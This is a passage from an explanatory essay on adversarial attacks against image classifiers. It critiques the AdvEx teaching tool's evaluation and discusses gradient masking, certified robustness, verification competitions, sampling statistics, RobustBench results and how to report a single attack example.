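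The scores before and after don't cover the same questions either. The 50% is an average over five questions, and the 93.33% is an average over 15, ten of which were new. You et al. tested the new questions separately and found a significant difference from the first quiz scores (p = 0.00221), but that difference could appear without any learning if the new questions were easier.

Some of the gain remains even if this objection is right. Participants answered an average of 14 of the 15 taught questions correctly. Even if they got all ten new questions right, their average on the five repeated questions must have risen from 2.5 (50%) to at least 4 (80%).

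Seeing the five taught questions in the first quiz may have helped participants by showing them what to look for in AdvEx, which had answers only to those questions. Familiarity alone can't explain the gain, because the four basic questions were repeated too and the scores on them didn't rise. The study had no follow-up test, so we don't know whether participants remembered any of it a week later.

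The study also evaluated AdvEx as a whole. Besides the single-image panel, participants had the tutorial, background text, scatterplots, accuracy bars and a second model. The tutorial itself explained what an adversarial attack is. Any of these could have produced the gain, and the quiz scores can't separate their effects.

In a questionnaire, all 12 participants agreed that they had learned about attacks and would recommend AdvEx, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 for both. Seven experts, six of them with teaching experience, then tried two attacks on four models and were also positive. Two of the seven were teachers who had been interviewed to inform the design. The experts' most useful feedback was specific criticism, for example that AdvEx didn't show the original prediction or let users compare two perturbation sizes side by side. They believed beginners would learn from AdvEx, but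 this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement of learning.

You and colleagues say they did not compare AdvEx with another tool because no existing one was a fair match. Adversarial-Playground has only a fraction of the functions in AdvEx's single-image panel, and Bluff deals with neurons inside the network. The researchers also did not compare AdvEx with ordinary teaching, because it is meant to supplement that teaching and because earlier studies of similar tools had not made that comparison either.

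These reasons aren't very convincing. Comparing a tool with one that has only some of its features is a good way to find out what the other features add. If AdvEx is meant to supplement teaching, the natural comparison is between teaching with it and without it. Comparing several tools is also practical. For *NeuroViz* (2026), 31 graduate students used seven tools for explaining neural networks, although those tools covered quite different subjects.

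### Do single examples help people predict a model?

Research on explanations of ordinary predictions tests understanding more strictly, by checking whether people can predict the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) uses two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered input. To isolate the effect of explanations, the experiment measures people's accuracy before and after they see them.

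The counterfactual version suits attacks particularly well. Suppose a learner watches the ten-number classifier change its label when every input moves by 0.5 in the worst direction, and is then asked what happens when only five of the inputs move. A learner who only remembers that the attack worked will expect it to work again, while one who understands the arithmetic will see that the score rises by 2.5, from −3 to −0.5, and that the label stays the same.

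Results from such tests are mixed. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), 78 people predicted the outputs of an image classifier. One group had no explanations, another had explanations of the model's general behaviour, and a third had these plus an explanation for each image. Adding the single-image explanations significantly improved people's average accuracy, to 82%. But each one explained the same image whose label people were predicting, so it may have given away part of the answer. The result doesn't show that they could predict the model's behaviour on an image without an explanation of it.

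*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) is closer to how people use an attack tool. Participants could edit texts and see how a classifier's prediction changed, and some also saw explanations of the prediction. When they later predicted the model's output for new texts, they did only slightly better than guessing, and those who had seen explanations did no better than those who hadn't. This was true even for linear models. Text differs from images, but the result suggests that letting people experiment with a classifier may not lead them to understand it.

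Explanations of single images can distract people from a simple pattern in a model's behavior. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), people did a counterfactual simulation task with an image model and described its behavior. One significant pattern was that the model's negative predictions did not change. Of those without explanations, 83.3% mentioned this, compared with 12.5% of those given ordinary explanations and 33.3% of those given specially constructed ones. People with explanations for every image mostly described reading them one at a time. Someone who studies the adversarial noise in one panda image after another might likewise miss that a model fails on nearly every image.

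Counterfactual explanations, the explanations most similar to attacks, have also had mixed results. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which they helped people predict an app's decisions in new cases. In another, which used a simulated app for diabetics, they helped no more than giving no explanation, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

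People's opinions are a poor substitute for these tests. *Evaluating Explainable AI* found that users' ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them in counterfactual simulation. AdvEx's median ratings of 6 out of 7 are good evidence that people liked it, but weak evidence that they understood the attack.

Learners may also come to trust a classifier less without understanding it better. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found that seeing a few errors was enough to lower people's trust in a digit classifier. An attack demonstration consists of errors, so it may just make learners suspicious of every prediction. The measure in *CX-ToM* (2021) guards against this by counting both the images a person correctly expects the model to get right and those they correctly expect it to get wrong.

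### Isolating the single-image view

To find out what the single-image view contributes, a study could assign learners at random to four groups. All would read the same short text about the fast gradient sign method, spend the same total time on the material and, apart from the text-only group, work with the same dozen images:

- The first group would have only the text.
- The second would also see still pictures of each clean image, its perturbation and the adversarial image, with both predictions.
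- The third would have AdvEx's single-image panel, with its slider, confidence bars and step-by-step animation.
- The fourth would have all of AdvEx.

Comparing the still-picture group with the single-image panel group would show what interaction adds. Comparing the single-image panel group with the full-tool group would show what the scatterplots, accuracy bars and second model add. The text-only group would show how much people learn without a worked example.

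Everyone would take one quiz beforehand and another afterwards, with different questions of equal difficulty. Half of the participants would take the two quizzes in the opposite order, so any remaining difference in difficulty would cancel out. A third quiz two weeks later would measure what people remembered.

The main test would show participants a new clean image with the model's confidence in each class and ask them to predict whether an attack of a given size would change the label. Half of the cases should be attacks that fail. Otherwise, if 90% of the attacks succeeded, someone who always answered "yes" would score 90% without understanding anything. Some questions should use random noise of the same size, and some should use images the model already misclassified.

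Such a study would need many more people than the AdvEx study had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 64 people per group, or 256 across all four groups. Seventeen per group would be enough to detect a difference of a full standard deviation, but a difference that large is unlikely between two groups that have read the same explanation.

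## What can one worked example not show?

A successful attack on one image proves that an attacker can fool this model on this image. Anyone who has the model and the file can check this by running the image through the model once. A failed attack proves much less, because the search may have missed an adversarial image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for defences. An attacker needs only one working method to break a defence, while the defender has to show that no method works.

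### When the gradient is useless

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, so they fail when it is zero or misleading, even if adversarial images are close by. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose the ten-number classifier rounds each input to a whole number before multiplying it by its weight. A tiny change to an input then has no effect on the score, so every derivative is zero and the fast gradient sign method changes nothing, however large ε is. The classifier can still be fooled, because moving each input by 0.51 in the usual directions pushes all ten to the next whole number and raises the score from −3 to 7. Rounding raised this input's threshold only from 0.3 to about 0.5, but the failed attack made it look as if no change could fool the classifier.

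Thermometer encoding, a similar defence, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.69, because the row changes only when the value passes a multiple of 0.1. The inventors knew that ordinary gradient steps wouldn't work on such rows, so they designed a special attack to test their defence. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 0.031, the network was 50% accurate under this attack.

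Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real network but replaced the jumps with ramps when they computed the gradient. Their attack cut accuracy to 1% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031, so every image that had survived the inventors' attack was vulnerable at the same perturbation size. A demonstration of the inventors' attack on one of those images would have shown the attack failing and wrongly suggested that the image was not vulnerable.

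The inventors also combined the encoding with adversarial training, and accuracy under their attack rose to 80%. The better attack reduced it to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The original results had already suggested that the inventors' attack was too weak, because images made to fool a different network had lowered accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it.

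Randomness can also weaken an attack. Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and the classifier was still 32.8% accurate under its inventors' strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over many random versions of the image. They counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the model ten times out of ten. Seven of the nine defences they studied relied on unusable gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly.

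They also list warning signs of gradient masking, several of which are easy to check on a single image:

- A one-step attack succeeds, but an iterative attack fails.
- An attack that doesn't use the model's gradients succeeds, but a white-box attack fails.
- Random sampling within ε finds an adversarial image that the gradient attack missed.
- The attack still fails when ε is large enough to turn the image into any other picture.

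The last sign would expose the rounding classifier immediately. Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not catch every case, so even when none of them appear, a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust.

It helps to try several attacks and keep the most damaging result for each image. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first and second of three pictures, and another fools it on the second and third. Either attack alone leaves the model with one correct answer, but using both leaves it with none. AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a widely accepted test, combines four attacks. If all four fail on an image, a fifth might still succeed.

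### What would settle a single image

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the label of a given image, so it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. The ten-number classifier is easy to certify. If no input changes by more than 0.2, no product can change by more than 0.2, so the score stays between −5 and −1. Because the score is always below zero, the label stays class 0.

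In a neural network, tracking ranges like this can underestimate the smallest possible margin. Suppose two hidden units both copy the same input, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the margin is 0.3 plus the first unit minus the second. The margin is always 0.3. But a method that tracks each unit's range separately includes the impossible case where the first unit is 0 and the second is 1, which gives a margin of −0.7. The method therefore can't certify the image, even though no attack exists.

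Splitting the input's range into quarters solves the problem. Within each quarter the two units can differ by at most 0.25, so the margin is at least 0.05. All four parts pass, and together they form a proof.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) distinguish between conservative and exact methods in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A conservative method either certifies the image or declines to answer, and it may decline even when the image is safe. An exact method, given enough time, either proves that no adversarial image exists within the limit or finds one. This can take too long, because the number of parts to check can grow exponentially as the method splits more inputs or hidden units.

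### What exact verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems, many of which involve deciding whether any perturbation within ε changes the label of a particular image. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools track linear relationships between units and split the problem only where necessary. The competition included residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for small photographs. It also included vision transformers, but the designers had to shrink them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. These transformers were only about 60% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, and pixel changes were limited to 1/255.

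A year later, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%) in the main track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). This result doesn't show what share of ordinary images a verifier can settle, because many of the questions concern aircraft controllers, databases or other systems with only a few inputs, and the image questions aren't a random sample. For several of the networks, the designers had removed images that were too easy to verify, and for the transformers they had also removed images on which a strong attack could fool the network.

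The largest network in the main track was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Only 18 questions were about it, and some of these allowed changes to just one pixel. A network's inclusion shows that people are trying to verify it, but doesn't establish that they can do so for any given photograph.

Ladner and colleagues also describe a larger test on six convolutional networks specially trained to be easier to certify. The previous year's winning tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions, one for each combination of test image and network. It ran out of time on 2,994 questions (5%) overall, and on 14% of those for one network.

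A verifier can also be wrong. In 2026 the winning tool gave one incorrect or unsupported answer in the main track, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to produce proofs with their "safe" verdicts, so that others can check them.

### Certifying a noisy version of the model

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier from the original one:

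1. Make many copies of the image and add random bell-curve noise to every pixel value.
2. Run each copy through the original classifier.
3. Return the label that comes up most often.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. If *p* is above one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that the new classifier's label can't change under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

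$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *p* = 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

Suppose we know only that 90% of the noisy copies get the label "panda". The proof uses the worst classifier that fits this fact. The classifier that is easiest to fool in a given direction has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. If 10% of the noise falls beyond this boundary, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. A perturbation shorter than that leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the panda side.

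The ten-number classifier has a flat boundary. With noise of 0.5, it assigns class 0 to 97.1% of noisy copies, and the formula gives a radius of 0.95, which equals the Euclidean distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that for linear classifiers with two classes, the formula always gives the true distance and smoothing doesn't change the labels.

For a neural network, smoothing changes the classifier, and the certificate covers only the smoothed version. The original network might label the clean panda correctly and still label it a gibbon after a tiny perturbation. The guarantee therefore requires using the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs per image and is less accurate. On ImageNet, a version that Cohen and colleagues trained with noise of 0.25 was 67% accurate on clean images, and 49% of images were both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. The best version for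 a radius of 3 was 44% accurate on clean images, and 12% of images were both correct and certified to that radius.

No one can calculate *p* exactly for a network, so the method estimates it from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the top label, a cautious user would put the lower 95% confidence limit, 0.883, into the formula instead of 0.9, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.60. More copies would bring the radius closer to 0.64, but a small chance of error always remains.

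A radius of 0.64 is also small. Changing all 150,528 values of a colour image by one 8-bit step, a difference nobody would see, gives a Euclidean length of about 1.5. Certifying an image against a change of that length with noise of 0.5 would require the classifier to give the same label to about 99.9% of the noisy copies.

### From one image to a rate

A certificate or a successful attack settles one image. How often an attack works on other images is a question about a rate, and a sample of one says very little about that. The table gives exact 95% intervals for images drawn at random from one collection, with the model, attack and ε held fixed:

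| Images tested | Labels changed | Rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% to 30.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 100 | 90 | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88.0% to 91.8% |

Both rows use 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval. For the first row, if the attack worked on only 2.5% of images, a single randomly chosen image would be one of them 2.5% of the time. For the second, if the attack worked on 30.8% of images, it would fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 2.5% of the time.

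These intervals assume a random draw, but the image in a figure is rarely chosen at random. Suppose an attack works on only 5% of images. A researcher who tries 20 images has a 64% chance of finding at least one success, and one who tries 100 has a 99% chance. The figure would look the same if the attack worked on 95% of images, so readers can't tell from it whether the attack is weak or strong. Choosing the success with the highest confidence adds a second bias, because readers will think successful attacks usually produce confidence that high.

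The choice of image can also make an attack look weaker, as with the low-confidence cases that Ding and colleagues chose for their heat maps. Either way, researchers can correct for this by saying how many images they tried and how they chose the one they show.

### How much does vulnerability vary?

One example can't show how easy other images are to attack. You et al. cite earlier research showing that an attack's effect depends on the image and its class, the model's design and training, and the attack method. They conclude that a few images can't represent a whole dataset.

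The verification test on 60,000 questions shows how much images can differ within one model. These are the results for four of the six networks:

| Network, images and ε | Correct on clean images | Proven safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Standard, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

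For the first network, 66% of the images are provably safe. Another 11% or so are classified correctly but are neither proven safe nor undecided, so the verifier presumably found an adversarial image for each. One worked example could come from either group. The wide network has fewer images proven safe, but the share with a known attack is presumably still about 11%, so its lower certified accuracy comes from undecided images.

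Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks on Inception v3 showed that how hard an attack is also depends on the target class. An example in which a panda image is misclassified as a gibbon doesn't show how hard it would be to get the same image classified as a school bus.

### Does the panda speak for present models?

The panda image is still good evidence about GoogLeNet, a 2014 network with ordinary training. Researchers have since trained many models to resist attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks such models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* counts 98 entries for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, and 30 for ImageNet with changes of up to 4/255.

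*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of RobustBench models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, using a limit of 4/255. That is at least four times the size of the panda's perturbation. Five of the models show the spread:

| Model and year | Clean accuracy | Under projected gradient descent | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, 2022 | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
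| Swin-B, 2024 | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| XCiT-S12, 2022 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, 2024 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S, 2023 | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |

AutoAttack fooled the ConvNeXt model on about 29% of the images it had classified correctly, and the older Swin-B on about 48%. An attack on a randomly chosen photograph could therefore easily fail on these models, even with a larger perturbation than the panda's. The two Swin-B models have the same number of parameters, but their accuracy under AutoAttack differs by 14 percentage points, probably because they were trained differently.

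The choice of attack also affects the comparison. The Wide ResNet is ahead of XCiT-S12 under projected gradient descent alone, but slightly behind under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test. The gap under AutoAttack is only seven images in 1,000, so the two models are nearly tied. But the Wide ResNet lost six points when the test switched to AutoAttack, while XCiT-S12 lost three.

Ordinary models are still vulnerable. Projected gradient descent fooled Nakkiran's CIFAR-10 network almost every time. The panda example fairly illustrates what can happen to a model not trained to resist attacks, but it is a poor guide to how often an attack will work on one of the RobustBench models.

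One worked example of an attack on a classifier is also a poor guide to models that answer questions about pictures. These models write text instead of choosing from a fixed list, so an attack can do harm without changing a label. In their attacks on confidence, Khanmohammadi and colleagues show that small pixel changes still affect such models, but they don't measure how often these changes produce wrong answers.

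### Errors that spoil a demonstration

Even a single successful attack proves something only if the program is correct. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM*, which attacks one photograph of a Labrador, is a useful case because it avoids some common errors but allows others.

Its pixel values run from −1 to 1, so its smallest perturbation, ε = 0.01, is 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Copying 0.01 into a program that uses the 0-to-1 scale causes the same error as with the panda's .007. If a network expects images with values from −1 to 1 but receives values from 0 to 1, every picture is in effect pale and low in contrast, and the network may make mistakes that have nothing to do with the attack.

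The tutorial clips the altered image to the allowed range. Without this step, a white pixel could end up brighter than white. The network could still process that pixel value, but no image file or screen could reproduce it, so the displayed image would differ from the one that fooled the model.

Rounding causes a similar mismatch. If the clean pixels are whole 8-bit values, saving the tutorial's adversarial image shrinks a change of 0.01 by about a fifth, to one 8-bit step of 0.0078. A change of less than half a step disappears. Saving as a JPEG alters the pixels further, and one group of researchers tested JPEG compression as a defence. The safest check is to save the image in a lossless format, reload it and report the model's prediction for the reloaded file.

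An image very close to the boundary may not even give the same result on two computers. Kaulen and colleagues found images and other inputs that violated a network's specification on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded their calculations differently. A perturbation slightly larger than the minimum avoids this problem.

The tutorial also shows the model's prediction for the clean photograph, so a reader can tell whether the model was wrong before the attack. This check matters on ImageNet, where all five models in the RobustBench table misclassify at least a fifth of clean images.

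A learner who replaces the Labrador with another picture also needs to change the true class in the code, which is set to 208, the number for "Labrador retriever". If the new picture is a cat and the number stays the same, the attack will push the image away from "Labrador retriever" instead of from "cat". The attack may well fail, and the learner could mistake the failure for robustness.

### What a report of one example should state

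Athalye and colleagues recommend specific claims that others can test, along with the source code and the trained model. For a single image, readers need the following:

- The model, where its weights came from, how its developers trained it, and what the program does to an image before the network receives it.
- Where the image came from, how the author chose it, and how many other images the author tried.
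- The predicted label and the logits before and after the attack. If there are too many classes to list, the margin and the top few classes will do.
- The attack method, its settings, what the attacker knew, and whether the attacker chose the wrong class in advance.
- The size of the perturbation, with the measure and the pixel scale, and whether the label still changes after saving and reloading the image.
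- How often random perturbations of the same size changed the label.
- After a failed attack, which other attacks the author tried and whether any of them worked at a much larger ε.
- For a certificate, its size, the measure of distance, and which classifier it covers.

A report on the ten-number classifier could be this short:

The linear classifier uses the weights from Karpathy's example. It correctly assigns his input, which has ten values, to class 0 with a score of −3 and 95.3% confidence. An untargeted white-box attack with the fast gradient sign method changes each value by 0.5. The score rises to 2, and the classifier predicts class 1 with 88.1% confidence. The values have no fixed range, and the program does not round them. Of the 1,024 ways to raise or lower every value by 0.5, 11 change the label. Direct calculation shows that changes of less than 0.3 per value cannot change it.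 Karpathy made up this input as an illustration, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often the attack works on other inputs.
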